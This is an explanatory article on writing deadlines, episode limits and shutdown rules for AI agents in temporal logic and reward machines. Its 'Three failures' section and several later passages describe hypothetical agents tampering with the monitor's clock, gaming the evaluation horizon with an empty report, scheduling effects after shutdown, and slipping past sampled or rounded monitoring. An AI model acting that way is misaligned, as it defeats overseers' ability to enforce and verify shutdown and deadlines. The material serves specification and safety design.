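# Specifying time limits for AI agents in temporal logic, and how such specifications fail

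## What it means to give an AI agent a time limit

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by choosing one action after another, such as a robot that moves boxes around a warehouse or a language model that writes files and sends emails. A time limit is a rule about when the agent must finish, how long it may act, or how quickly it must stop. People usually state such rules in ordinary language ("have it done by five"), which works better between colleagues than for software. Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for describing the order and timing of events. A designer can use it to write these rules precisely enough for a computer to check whether an agent kept them.

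AI agents need time limits even for routine work. *Setting Limits*, a documentation page for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing language-model agents, says that models get stuck on tasks they have no realistic prospect of completing and sometimes run commands that hang indefinitely. Time limits matter more when someone asks an agent to shut down, because the person wants it to stop soon, and stopping a year later would defeat the purpose of the request.

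A small example will do for most of what follows. An office agent has a report to write, and its designer wants three things:

- The agent must file the report by step 10, where a step is one action.
- If someone asks it to stop, it must be off within 3 steps.
- The episode ends after step 10, and the agent must do nothing after the end.

Under these rules, a stop request at step 4 may leave no time for the report, so the designer has to decide which duty takes priority. A request at step 9 gives the agent until step 12, and people may have stopped watching by then.

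### Runs, labels and rewards

As the agent works, the office passes through a sequence of states, called a run or trace: no report, half a draft, a full draft, a report in the outbox. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat every run as infinite, repeating the last state forever if the program halts. So if an agent shuts down at step 6, its run still has a state at step 7 and at every step after that. Reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error from numerical feedback, often uses finite runs instead, which end after a fixed number of steps.

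To judge a run, a designer picks a few propositions, which are basic statements that are true or false at each moment, such as "the report is in the outbox", "someone has asked for a stop" and "the agent is off". A labelling function decides which of them hold in which states. Alechina and Logan's lecture slides, *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning and Temporal Logic*, use the video game Minecraft, with propositions such as "it is night" and "the agent is at the shed". The rule that the agent stays in the shed at night requires the second proposition to be true in every state where the first is true. The labelling function is given in a theoretical problem, but somebody has to build it for an agent in an office. It might be a script that looks in the outbox for a file called "report", and it would accept an empty file with that name.

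The usual model of the agent's surroundings is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting distribution, and the probabilities of the next state for each state and action. If the office agent presses "send", the report might reach the outbox with probability 0.95 and bounce with probability 0.05. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The agent's policy is a rule that maps each state to an action or to a distribution over actions.

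Designers traditionally tell a learning agent what to do through a reward, a number that it receives for each action in each state. An episode is one bounded attempt at the task; Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook, give plays of a game and trips through a maze as examples. The horizon is the number of steps over which somebody scores the behaviour. With a horizon of H steps, in the notation of Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, the agent learns a policy π that maximises

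J_H(π) = E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_{H−1}],

the expected sum of the first H rewards. If H is 10, an eleventh reward can be as large or as terrible as one likes without changing J_H.

Rewards are hard to get right. Alechina and Logan describe a toy boat race in which the boat earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow. The agent learns to collect points by moving back and forth over a single tile instead of going round the course. To fix this, they propose stating the order of the tiles in temporal logic. After the "up" tile, the boat may not touch "up" again until it has reached "right", and so on round the track.

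Such a statement is a specification. Jothimurugan and colleagues treat it as assigning each run a 1 if the run meets the requirement and a 0 if it doesn't, and the agent aims to maximise the probability of a 1. For a warehouse robot with a target g and obstacles o, the specification can be as short as "eventually g, and always not o". Specifications are appealing partly because they apply to the whole run, so they can take earlier steps into account. A robot that has to go to a place and come back may cross the same corridor twice, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot distinguish the outward trip from the return, but a specification can. Deadlines need the same kind of memory, because a half-written draft is fine at step 2 but a problem at step 9.

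### Deadlines, episode limits and stop requests

The office agent's three rules correspond to three kinds of time limit, which are easy to confuse because each may appear in a configuration file as the number 10.

A deadline is part of the task. If a report is due by step 10, delivering it at step 11 is a failure, even if the report is excellent. An episode limit caps the length of one attempt, and whoever runs the experiment sets it. A robot learning to walk has no deadline for walking, but its trainers still reset the simulation every thousand steps or so. The duty to stop after a request differs from both because its countdown starts only when the request arrives, which in many runs never happens.

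Confusing a deadline with an episode limit has caused practical problems in reinforcement learning. Older versions of Gym, a widely used library of training environments, gave one "done" signal for every kind of ending. Its successor, Gymnasium, has separate signals for termination and truncation. According to Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, an episode terminates when the environment reaches a specific condition, such as the goal, and is truncated when the agent hits a maximum number of steps that its observations do not contain. A time limit inherent in the task counts as termination, and Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* adds that preserving the Markov property then requires representing the remaining time. For example, if the office agent's state shows only the draft, identical drafts at steps 2 and 9 appear to be the same state, even though the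 agent's chances of meeting the deadline differ.

The assumption that an agent doesn't know its episode limit fits a simulated robot better than a language model with access to files. An agent that can read its own configuration, or guess the usual cut-off from experience, may well plan around the limit.

### Steps, seconds and computation

Setting a limit of "by step 10" also means choosing how to measure time. Designers can count steps, measure wall-clock time (the time on an ordinary clock), or measure the computation that the agent uses. Inspect offers versions of all three, letting a tester cap turns (calls to the model that produce a message), messages of any kind, elapsed time, tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes), or money.

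These measures can differ widely. A single step that uses few tokens may start a command that runs for an hour, and a model can use thousands of tokens thinking before it takes any action. Even "time" is ambiguous. Besides its limit on clock time, Inspect has a limit on working time, which excludes waiting, such as for a busy model provider or for a person to approve an action. This is fairer to an agent that has to wait. But Inspect does not count background processes that keep running during a wait, so UK AISI warns that working time can be an undercount and that a test "can run much longer than its working limit". It advises testers always to set a clock-time limit as well, and the sample code pairs a 10-minute working-time limit with a 30-minute clock-time limit.

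Even an honest agent can exceed the time limit its designer intended while staying within the limit the software enforces.

### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists had terms for requirements on runs long before anyone applied them to AI agents. In 1967, Robert Floyd showed how to prove that an ordinary sequential program can stop only with a correct answer (partial correctness) and that it does stop (termination). Leslie Lamport began writing algorithms for several concurrent processes in 1973 and turned to Floyd's work to prove them correct. Lamport (2024) recalls in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* that few such algorithms were supposed to terminate, so Floyd's two properties had to be generalised. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) called the generalisations safety and liveness. A safety property states that something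 will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen.

Temporal logic entered computer science in the same year, with Pnueli's *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977). Pnueli was interested in programs such as operating systems, for which halting is abnormal and correctness means responding to every request. His central notion was "eventually", meaning that whenever a request arrives, a response follows at some later point. He deliberately left to others the question of how much later, such as whether a response takes 10 milliseconds or 10 seconds, and rejected an earlier proposal to add a real-time clock as "too gross and powerful" for the purpose. The field's founding paper therefore had no measure of elapsed time, which deadlines require, and later work had to add one.

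Alpern and Schneider precisely defined the distinction between safety and liveness properties. If a run violates a safety property, there is an identifiable point after which no continuation can satisfy the property. Any finite beginning of a run can be continued in a way that satisfies a liveness property. They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, if "The agent stays in the office until it has filed the report" implies that the report does get filed, it combines "it never leaves before filing" (safety) and "it eventually files" (liveness).

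Whether the specification sets a time bound matters a good deal for shutdown. If it says only that the agent is eventually off after a stop request, an agent that has ignored the request for a million steps has not yet violated it, because the agent could still switch off at the next step. A monitor, meaning an automaton that reads the labels and the clock and reports whether the run breaks the specification, could never report a violation. If the specification instead requires the agent to be off within 3 steps, and the request arrives at step 4, an agent that is still on at step 7 has violated it, whatever happens afterwards.

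A requirement that something happen within a stated time is often called bounded liveness, though it behaves mostly like safety. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, explains that as long as time keeps advancing, the clock will reach the limit whatever the agent does, so a failure to respond must show up. He therefore defines safety and liveness relative to a condition, such as the progress of time. This condition is easy to take for granted for software on ordinary hardware with an ordinary clock. But if the limit is 3 and the agent can hold the clock at 2, the deadline never arrives, and as with a requirement to respond "eventually", there is no point at which the agent can be shown to have failed.

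### Three failures

**Clock tampering** is changing what the monitor's clock reads, how fast it advances, or which work counts as timed. Suppose the office agent reaches step 9 with half a draft, finds that the step counter is a number in a file, and sets it back to 2. Eight steps later it files the report. The counter reads 10, so the monitor reports success, although it is really step 17. Moving the writing into a background process that the timer does not count would have a similar effect without changing the counter. The definition does not depend on motive, so an agent that resets the counter while tidying up files has also tampered with the clock. Sutton and Barto place the computation of reward in the environment because the agent "cannot change it arbitrarily", and most uses of a clock rest on the same unstated assumption about the counter.

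**Horizon gaming** is behaviour that scores well only because of where the evaluation ends. The office agent leaves everything to the last moment and files an empty document at step 10. This makes the label "the report is in the outbox" true, so the agent formally meets the deadline. A colleague opens the file at step 11, but the evaluation has already ended. The agent succeeds partly because the label is crude, and a check for empty files would catch it. This is still horizon gaming, because a longer evaluation would change the verdict. The shuffling boat is not gaming the horizon, since it collects points for as long as the race lasts.

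**Post-deadline influence** covers effects that an agent sets in motion before a deadline and that continue after it. Suppose that at step 8 the office agent schedules a job to run at step 50, such as sending an email to every client. It then files a proper report and switches off on time. If "do nothing after the end" means that the agent issues no commands after step 10, it has obeyed. But many later effects are welcome. The report is useful only because somebody reads it later, so banning all later effects would ban the task. The specification therefore has to distinguish somebody reading the report at step 30 from the email at step 50, and a proposition about whether the agent is on or off cannot do that.

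The scheduled job is especially easy to miss in a finite record. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies on specifying and enforcing safe behaviour in language-model agents, defines a plan as a finite sequence of actions. Under its definition, a plan is safe if the finite trace it produces satisfies a temporal-logic formula. A trace that stops at step 10 includes the act of scheduling at step 8 but not the email. The review also finds that monitoring agents as they run is the most mature way of enforcing such formulas, though the guarantees so far cover only single steps or short horizons.

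In all three stories, the monitor can work as designed and still report that the agent kept its limits. A specification constrains runs as the monitor records them, so it is unclear what it guarantees about an agent that can affect what the monitor records or when it stops recording. The answer may differ between failures. Scoring a few more steps might expose the empty report, but it would not help with a counter that the agent can rewrite.

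## Writing deadlines, episode limits and shutdown in temporal logic

Before software can check the office agent's three rules, someone has to turn them from English into formulas. The usual tool is linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for infinite runs. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, give its grammar in one line, where a is any proposition:

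φ ::= a | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | φ ∨ φ | Xφ | Gφ | Fφ | φ U φ

The symbols ¬, ∧ and ∨ mean "not", "and" and "or", and φ → ψ is short for "if φ then ψ". The capital letters deal with time. At step i of a run:

- Xφ ("next") is true if φ is true at step i + 1.
- Fφ ("eventually") is true if φ is true at step i or some later step.
- Gφ ("always") is true if φ is true at step i and every later step.
- ψ U φ ("until") is true if φ is true at step i or some later step, and ψ is true at every step from i until then.

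A run satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0. Yang and colleagues translate three standard reinforcement learning exercises into formulas. Balancing a pole on a cart is G up, getting a car to its goal is F goal, and swinging a pendulum upright and holding it there is F G up. Swapping the operators in the last formula to get G F up would only require the pendulum to keep returning to the top, so it could swing in circles forever.

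### Adding the numbers

The obvious formula for the first rule, F filed, sets no deadline, so an agent could satisfy it by filing the report in a thousand years. Heim and Dimitrova (2023) give an example of this problem in *Taming Large Bounds in Synthesis from Bounded-Liveness Specifications (Full Version)*. A controller for the front door of an office building must keep the door locked at night and unlocked otherwise, and in a fire the door must eventually open. Software that builds controllers from specifications can meet all of these requirements with a controller that responds to a fire at night by opening the door in the morning.

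Bounded operators fix this. F[0,k] p is true at step i if p is true at some step from i to i + k. The office agent's rules become:

- F[0,10] filed: the report is in the outbox by step 10.
- G(stop_request → F[0,3] off): whenever someone asks for a stop, the agent is off at that step or one of the next three.
- F[0,11] G off: by step 11, the first after the episode, the agent is off and stays off.

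LTL's grammar contains no numbers, but it doesn't need any, because F[0,k] p is an abbreviation for

p ∨ Xp ∨ XXp ∨ … ,

where the last term has k X's. With k = 10 this has 11 copies of p and 55 X's. Nesting it as p ∨ X(p ∨ X(p ∨ …)) brings the X's down to 10, but the formula still grows in proportion to k. A deadline of one day in seconds needs 86,401 copies of p, although the number 86,400 takes only 17 binary digits to write. This is why Heim and Dimitrova call the expansion exponentially larger than the bounded formula.

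Software can track a deadline by expanding its formula one step at a time. F[0,50] p is equivalent to p ∨ X F[0,49] p, so if p is false now, F[0,49] p must hold at the next step, and so on down to F[0,0] p, which requires p immediately. Heim and Dimitrova replace this chain of 51 formulas with one formula and a countdown timer. They prove that the blow-up is unavoidable in the worst case, but the timer often helps. In one of their examples with a timer of 1,000, the exact calculation takes 1,000 rounds and an approximation takes 7.

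The second formula allows an agent to receive a request at step 4, switch off at step 6 and come back on at step 7, because "off" only has to be true once. Replacing F[0,3] off with F[0,3] G off prevents this, but also rules out ever restarting the agent. A more practical version is G(stop_request → F[0,3] (off W restart)), which uses the "weak until" operator W. The expression off W restart means that the agent stays off until someone restarts it, or forever if nobody does.

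The designer also has to decide whether stopping or filing the report takes priority when a stop request leaves no time for the report. The formula F[0,10] (filed ∨ stop_request) gives stopping priority, since a request by step 10 cancels the deadline. However, an agent that has written nothing by step 10 also satisfies the formula if a request arrives at that step.

### What a monitor can detect, and when

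Yang and colleagues use an older classification of LTL formulas, based on what a finite prefix of a run can determine. A formula is finitary if, for some fixed horizon H, the first H states of any run determine whether the run satisfies it. It is a guarantee formula if every run that satisfies it has a finite prefix that proves it does, and a safety formula if every run that violates it has a finite prefix that proves the violation. A formula is finitary exactly when it is both a guarantee formula and a safety formula.

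| Formula | Class | When a monitor can report a violation | When a monitor can report success |
|---|---|---|---|
| F[0,10] filed | Finitary | At step 10, if the report is still missing | As soon as the report is in the outbox |
| G(stop_request → F[0,3] off) | Safety, not finitary | 3 steps after a request, if the agent has been on throughout | Never |
| F[0,11] G off | Safety, not finitary | At the first step from 11 onwards with the agent on | Never |
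| F off | Guarantee, not finitary | Never | As soon as the agent is off |
| F G off | Neither safety nor guarantee | Never | Never |

For F[0,10] filed, the horizon is the 11 states from step 0 to step 10. The request rule has no such horizon, because an agent that has obeyed it so far may still refuse a later request to stop. At best, a monitor can report "no violation yet", so a finite run does not justify test software printing "passed" at step 10.

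F[0,11] G off combines "eventually" and "always", and is equivalent to being off at every step from 11 onwards. For example, an agent that is off for good from step 8 is also off for good from step 11. An agent that is on at step 11 or any later step therefore violates the formula.

The request rule is a safety property only because it has a time bound. The monitor needs very little memory to check the rule, because it only counts the steps since the oldest unanswered request. If the agent is off by that request's deadline, it also meets the deadlines of any later requests.

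F G off requires an agent to eventually stay off forever, but it sets no deadline. Suppose an agent starts off and can either stay off forever or wake once, at any time, for a single step before turning off for good. Every run satisfies F G off. But no single k makes F[0,k] G off true on all runs, because the agent can always wake later than k. Knowing that the agent satisfies F G off is therefore not enough to know when it is safe to stop watching it.

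A formula's class also affects whether a learning algorithm can have a performance guarantee, the main subject of Yang and colleagues' paper.

### Runs that end

Test software records finite runs, but LTL is defined over infinite ones. In *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013), De Giacomo and Vardi examined LTLf, which has the same syntax as LTL but is interpreted over finite traces. Xφ is true only if there is a next step and φ is true there, while F and G cover only positions up to the last one.

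On a finite trace, G F off and F G off both mean that the agent is off at the last position. An agent that works through steps 0 to 9 and is off at step 10, the last step, satisfies F G off. Nesting the operators still works when an implication separates them. For example, G(stop_request → F off) requires the agent to be off at some point between each request and the end of the trace.

A designer has to choose between two versions of "next", which differ at the last position of a trace. *LeanLTL* (2025), a framework for temporal logics in the proof assistant Lean, defines strong next as false there and weak next as true. De Giacomo and Vardi's X is strong next. Suppose that at step 9 someone asks the office agent to stop, and the trace ends at step 10 with the agent still on. The agent has three steps to stop, so its time runs until step 12. With strong next, the request rule is false, and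 the agent has failed before its time was up. With weak next, the rule is true, and it would be true for any request from step 8 onwards, whatever the agent did.

The third rule has a worse problem because it concerns only steps after the trace ends. With strong next, F[0,11] G off reduces to "off at step 10", while its LTL equivalent, 11 X's followed by G off, is false on every trace that ends at step 10. If weak next replaces each X, the formula is true on every such trace. So the three versions can have different truth values on the same trace, and none of them depends on what the agent does at step 11.

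De Giacomo and Vardi also translate LTLf into ordinary LTL, which shows the limitation exactly. They add a proposition called Tail, which is true up to the end of the finite trace and false forever after, and require anything the formula says must happen to happen while Tail is true. Once Tail is false, the other propositions can take any values, so the email scheduled for step 50 cannot change whether the formula holds.

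### Seconds instead of steps

LTL counts only steps. Metric temporal logic (MTL) attaches intervals of measured time to the operators instead. A typical requirement, from Ouaknine and Worrell (2008), in *Some Recent Results in Metric Temporal Logic*, is that a shutdown follows every alarm in 10 time units unless the all-clear sounds first:

G(alarm → (F(0,10) allclear ∨ F{10} shutdown))

F(0,10) means at some time strictly between 0 and 10 units from now, and F{10} means after exactly 10 units. Time here is dense, meaning there is another moment between any two. An event can happen at 3.2 seconds or at 3.21.

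Dense time requires a choice between observing a system continuously and checking formulas only at events, such as changes of state. Bouyer, Laroussinie and colleagues (2017) show in *Timed Temporal Logics* that this choice can change whether a formula is true. In their example, a system starts in state a and jumps to state c at time 3.2. The formula "within 2 time units there is a moment from which c eventually follows" is true under continuous observation, since time 1 is such a moment. It is false if only events count, because no event occurs in the first 2 units. The formula "not in a, until c" is false under continuous observation, because the system is in a until time 3.2. It is true if only events count, because there is no event before 3.2 at which to check.

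For the office agent, this matters most when a monitor samples its state. Suppose the monitor checks once a second and finds the agent off at 11 and 12 seconds. If the agent woke at 11.4, sent an email and was off again by 11.6, the samples satisfy G off even though the agent's actual behavior violated it. Rounding can also hide a violation. If a stop request arrives at 4.1 seconds and the agent shuts down at 7.9, the delay is 3.8 seconds. A log that rounds times down to whole seconds puts the request at 4 and the shutdown at 7, so a 3-second limit appears to hold.

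A monitor that observes only events can also raise false alarms. If "off" stands for the event of switching off, an agent that is already off when the request arrives cannot produce that event, so the monitor will report that it failed to respond.

Researchers have generally held that continuous observation makes MTL strictly more expressive. Foughali (2026), in *Revisiting the expressiveness of metric temporal logic*, disputes this for standard models of timed executions, arguing that evaluating formulas at arbitrary moments adds no expressive power. Even if Foughali is right, the same formula can still be true of a run under one kind of observation and false under the other, so a specification must state which kind it assumes.

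Signal temporal logic replaces true-or-false propositions with comparisons on measured quantities. "Off" might become "the machine draws less than 1 watt". Each formula then has a robustness score as well as a truth value. For "power < 1", the score at a given moment is 1 minus the power in watts. "And" takes the smaller of two scores, "or" takes the larger, and "not" flips the sign. G takes the lowest score over its interval, and F takes the highest. A positive score means the formula is true, and a negative score means it is false. If the lowest power in the 3 seconds after a request is 1.5 watts, F[0,3] (power < 1) scores −0.5, which shows both that the formula is false and that the power missed the threshold by 0.5 watts.

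However, the score is a margin in watts, so it doesn't reflect how early the agent shuts down. An agent scores 0.8 whether it drops to 0.2 watts immediately or at the last moment. Since F takes the highest score, a brief dip also counts as much as a lasting shutdown, so the designer still needs G to require the agent to stay off.

### Timed automata

Engineers often model a system with time limits as a timed automaton, which is a finite automaton with clocks. As Bouyer and colleagues define it, all the clocks run at the same rate, and each edge between states has a guard, which is a condition on the clocks such as x ≤ 3, and a list of clocks to reset to zero. The automaton can let time pass in its current state or follow an edge whose guard is true.

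The report deadline needs three states, Writing, Done and Failed, and one clock y, which starts at zero and never resets. An edge with the guard y ≤ 10 leads from Writing to Done when the report reaches the outbox. Another edge, with the guard y > 10, leads from Writing to Failed. No edge leaves Failed.

The automaton for the stop rule needs a clock x that it can reset. It starts in Idle. When someone requests a stop while the agent is on, the automaton moves to Waiting and resets x. If the agent goes off while x ≤ 3, the automaton returns to Idle, and if x passes 3 first, it moves to Failed. Further requests in Waiting have no effect.

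To check an agent against the rule, a designer can run this automaton alongside a timed automaton that models the agent and test whether the pair can ever reach Failed. The clock can take infinitely many values, but if the automata only compare x with whole numbers up to 3, those values fall into eight groups: the four values 0, 1, 2 and 3, the three gaps between them, and everything above 3. With several clocks, the groups also depend on which clock will reach its next whole number first. The designer can then search a finite graph of these groups and the automata's states. Bouyer and colleagues report that the problem is PSPACE-complete, so the memory required grows only polynomially with the size of the automata.

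A designer could also describe the requirement as an arbitrary timed automaton and ask whether it allows every run of the agent. That problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly in all cases. This is one reason researchers developed timed logics for stating requirements.

### Which questions a computer can answer

There are two standard questions about a timed formula. Model checking asks whether every run of a given timed automaton satisfies it. Satisfiability asks whether any run at all could, which is useful for catching rules that contradict each other. Ouaknine and Worrell collect the answers for several fragments of MTL. With continuous observation, they are as follows, where EXPSPACE means that the memory required may grow exponentially:

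| Logic | Timing it can express | Model checking | Satisfiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL | Order only | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| MTL with only upper or lower bounds | "Within 3 seconds", "after at least 3 seconds" | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| MITL | Any interval longer than a single instant | EXPSPACE | EXPSPACE |
| Coflat MTL | Exact times too, with some restrictions on nesting | EXPSPACE | Undecidable |
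| Full MTL | Exact times anywhere | Undecidable | Undecidable |

An ordinary deadline such as "off within 3 seconds of a request" belongs to the second row, so by this measure both questions are about as hard for it as for LTL.

Allowing formulas to specify exact times makes satisfiability undecidable when time is dense. A formula such as G(p ↔ F{1} p) requires p to hold at a given moment if and only if it holds one time unit later, so every pattern of p within one unit repeats in the next. Because time is dense, a single unit can contain any number of events. A formula can therefore encode a computer's entire memory as a pattern of events in one unit, and require the next unit to encode that memory after one step of computation. An algorithm that could decide whether any such formula is satisfiable could also decide whether any given program halts, which is impossible.

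Metric interval temporal logic (MITL) avoids this by banning intervals that consist of a single instant. Alur, Feder and Henzinger introduced it in *The Benefits of Relaxing Punctuality* and proved that it is decidable. A designer can still specify a shutdown between 2.99 and 3.01 seconds after a request, but not at exactly 3 seconds. The ban is stricter than some tasks require. For example, a computer can check "off exactly 3 seconds after every request" against a given model of the agent, because the formula is coflat.

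If formulas are evaluated only at events, both questions become decidable for full MTL over finite runs, but the running time grows too fast for general use. If all times are whole numbers, the complexity of both drops to EXPSPACE. Building an agent to meet a timed specification is harder than checking an agent against one. Heim and Dimitrova note that this problem is undecidable even for MITL unless the designer limits the controller's clocks and guards in advance, and they use whole time steps partly to avoid it.

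### Formulas that run on a separate clock

The formulas so far apply to every step or every event. In *Regular Clocks for Temporal Task Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, De Giacomo, Favorito and Patrizi have the designer write one LTLf formula for the task and another for the clock. The clock ticks at a step if the trace so far satisfies the clock formula, and the task formula applies only to the steps with ticks. In one of their examples, the clock ticks whenever *a* is true. If a trace has five steps and *a* holds only at the first and fourth, the task formula applies to just those two steps.

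A separate clock makes some specifications much shorter. For example, if the task is Xp and the clock ticks whenever q is true, p has to hold at the second tick. Without the separate clock, the equivalent formula is ¬q U (q ∧ X(¬q U (p ∧ q))), which is harder to read. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that an equivalent ordinary LTLf formula always exists, but their method of finding it can involve four successive exponential increases in size. Turning the task and the clock into automata and combining those needs much less computation, since it takes polynomial time in the size of the two automata.

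For the office agent, a designer could make the clock tick once for each call to the language model or once for each minute of working time. The same formula, F[0,10] filed, would then require filing within ten calls or within ten minutes of working time. If the clock ticks only when the agent acts, an agent that does nothing never reaches the tenth tick, and a monitor that waits for that tick never reports a missed deadline. Events between ticks, including an email, also do not affect whether the task formula holds.

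### Mistakes that need no clever agent

Even a designer who picks a suitable logic can write the wrong formula, and many such formulas are true for trivial reasons. If nobody asks the agent to stop, G(stop_request → F[0,3] off) is true whatever the agent does, so a thousand test runs without a request would all pass without showing whether the agent shuts down when asked. The same happens if the labelling function sets stop_request only when someone presses a red button, but people type "please stop" into a chat window instead. The filing rule, F[0,10] filed, is also trivially true at step 0 if last week's report is still in the outbox.

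Assumptions can make a formula trivially true as well. The designer may not want to blame the agent for failures of the network, and so writes

(G network_up) → G(stop_request → F[0,3] off).

If the network drops out for one step, G network_up is false, so the whole formula is true and the agent has no duty to stop for the rest of the run. Attaching the condition to each request would be better, because an outage at step 1 would then not excuse the agent from stopping at step 9.

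The definition of "off" is another common weak point, because the proposition can check too little of the system even when the formula is correct. The simplest definition is that the agent's main process has ended, but this can be true while other processes the agent started are still running. If "off" instead means that no calls to the language model are in progress, an agent waiting for a long command to finish also counts as off.

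Finally, a deadline can start from the wrong event. If the three steps start when the agent reads the stop request, the countdown has not started for an agent in the middle of an hour-long command, though the person who sent the request probably thinks it has. A small change to the automaton for the stop rule, resetting its clock at every request instead of only at the first, lets each repeated request extend the deadline. Someone who asks at step 4, gets no response, and asks again at steps 6 and 8 has then given the agent until step 11 instead of step 7.

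Using a language model for the translation doesn't remove these problems. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from English into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, kept the intended meaning. PDDL is not a temporal logic, so the figures may not carry over. But the review reports that translations into formal languages in general, including LTL, are usually valid syntax even when their meaning is wrong, so a syntax checker will accept many incorrect translations.

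## Turning a timed specification into a reward

A designer can use F[0,10] filed to judge a finished run, but most learning algorithms need a number after every action. Designers usually get these numbers by turning the formula into an automaton and attaching rewards to it.

### The standard pipeline

The method has four steps:

1. Translate the formula into an automaton that reads the labels of a run. For F[0,10] filed, the automaton counts steps. It moves to an accepting state when the report reaches the outbox, or to a failed state if step 10 comes and the report is still missing.
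2. Combine the automaton with the MDP. The result, called the product, is a larger MDP whose states are pairs (s, q), where s is a state of the office and q is a state of the automaton. After an action, the office moves to s′ with its usual probability, and the automaton moves to the state q′ that its rules give for q and the new labels.
3. Pay a reward on the automaton's accepting transitions and nothing on the others.
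4. Run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on the product.

A common choice for the last step is Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s, q, a) of how much reward will follow if the agent takes action a in the state (s, q). After each action, it updates the estimate:

Q(s, q, a) ← Q(s, q, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, q′, a′) − Q(s, q, a)]

Here r is the reward, α is the learning rate, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

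*Reinforcement learning with timed constraints for robotics motion planning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to formulas in metric interval temporal logic. In one example, a robot must keep visiting place a and place b, each within its own time window. The automaton has one state for each place and a sink state, which it enters permanently if the robot misses a window. The robot earns a positive reward only if it meets all the time constraints. It learned to meet its time limits in simulations on a 5 × 5 grid, a 10 × 10 grid that it could only partly observe, and an office floor. The simulations count time in steps, so they avoid the difficulties of dense time.

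The agent's policy must depend on the automaton's state as well as the office's. Suppose someone presses a stop button at step 4 and lets go. At step 5 the office looks the same as if nobody had pressed the button, but the automaton is in its Waiting state. A policy that depends only on the office's state must act the same way in both cases, so it either fails to switch the agent off after a request or switches it off without one. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (2023) notes more generally that a strategy that needs no memory on the product may need memory on the original MDP.

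Formulas about infinite runs complicate the third step. The standard tool for them is a Büchi automaton, which accepts a run if it takes accepting transitions infinitely often. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) stresses that the frequency of these transitions doesn't matter. A run that takes one every hundred steps forever satisfies the formula, while a run that takes one at every step for a thousand steps and then never again does not. A learner that simply adds up discounted rewards may prefer the run that fails, which is one reason guarantees for such formulas are limited.

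Some formulas also require the automaton to guess. For F G off, it guesses when the agent has switched off for the last time, and it rejects the run if the agent comes back on after that. In the product, the learner makes this guess as an extra action.

### Reward machines

A designer can also skip the formula and write the automaton directly, with whatever rewards seem useful. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced reward machines for this purpose. Given a set of propositions P, a reward machine is a tuple ⟨U, u₀, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩, where:

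- U is a finite set of machine states, and u₀ is the initial one.
- δᵤ : U × 2^P → U gives the next machine state. The set 2^P contains every possible combination of true propositions.
- δᵣ : U × U → [S × A × S → ℝ] gives a reward function for each move between machine states. That function can then take account of the environment's state, the action and the next state.

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gives a later version of the definition, which adds a set F of terminal states and attaches the reward functions to single machine states instead of moves. It also defines a simple reward machine, in which δᵣ : U × 2^P → ℝ returns a plain number. The paper's running example is a robot that must deliver coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in u₀ and moves to u₁ when the robot picks up coffee. If the robot then reaches the office,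 the machine gives a reward of 1 and stops. If the robot steps on a decoration at any point, the machine stops and gives no reward.

The same kind of machine can express the deadline for the report. Let wₖ mean that the agent has used k steps and the report is not yet in the outbox. The machine starts in w₀ and follows these rules after each action:

| Current state | Report now in the outbox | Report still missing |
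|---|---|---|
| w₀ to w₈ | Pay 1 and stop | Pay 0 and move from wₖ to wₖ₊₁ |
| w₉ | Pay 1 and stop | Pay 0 and stop |

The machine needs all ten counting states. If it used the same state after 2 steps as after 9, it would have to give the same reward for filing two actions later in both cases. One of those rewards would be wrong, because filing at step 4 meets the deadline and filing at step 11 misses it. The same argument works for any two counts, so a deadline of k steps needs k counting states, and a one-day deadline counted in seconds needs 86,400.

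Adding rules multiplies the number of states. The stop rule needs one state for when no request is pending and three more to count the steps since a request. While the report is outstanding, a machine that tracks both rules needs up to 10 × 4 = 40 states. A reward machine also cannot count without limit, because U is finite. For example, Toro Icarte and colleagues note that it cannot track the number of visits to a state.

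A designer can avoid the counting states by including the step number in the environment's state. A single machine state is then enough, because the reward depends only on the environment's state. But this only moves the counter from the machine to the environment, and the learner still has to learn what to do at each count.

### Training every machine state at once

Splitting the task into ten counts would normally mean that the agent has to learn how to send a report ten times over. Toro Icarte and colleagues avoid this with counterfactual experience. The learner knows the machine's rules, so after one real transition from s to s′ it can work out what the machine would have done from any of its states. It therefore learns from a whole set of experiences, one for each machine state ū:

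⟨s, ū, a, δᵣ(ū)(s, a, s′), s′, δᵤ(ū, L(s, a, s′))⟩

L is the labelling function. Suppose the office agent presses "send" in w₃ and the message bounces. From this one event, the learner learns that pressing "send" in w₅ could have led to w₆, and that pressing it in w₉ could have led to a missed deadline. If the message arrives instead, the learner assigns the action a reward of 1 at all ten counts.

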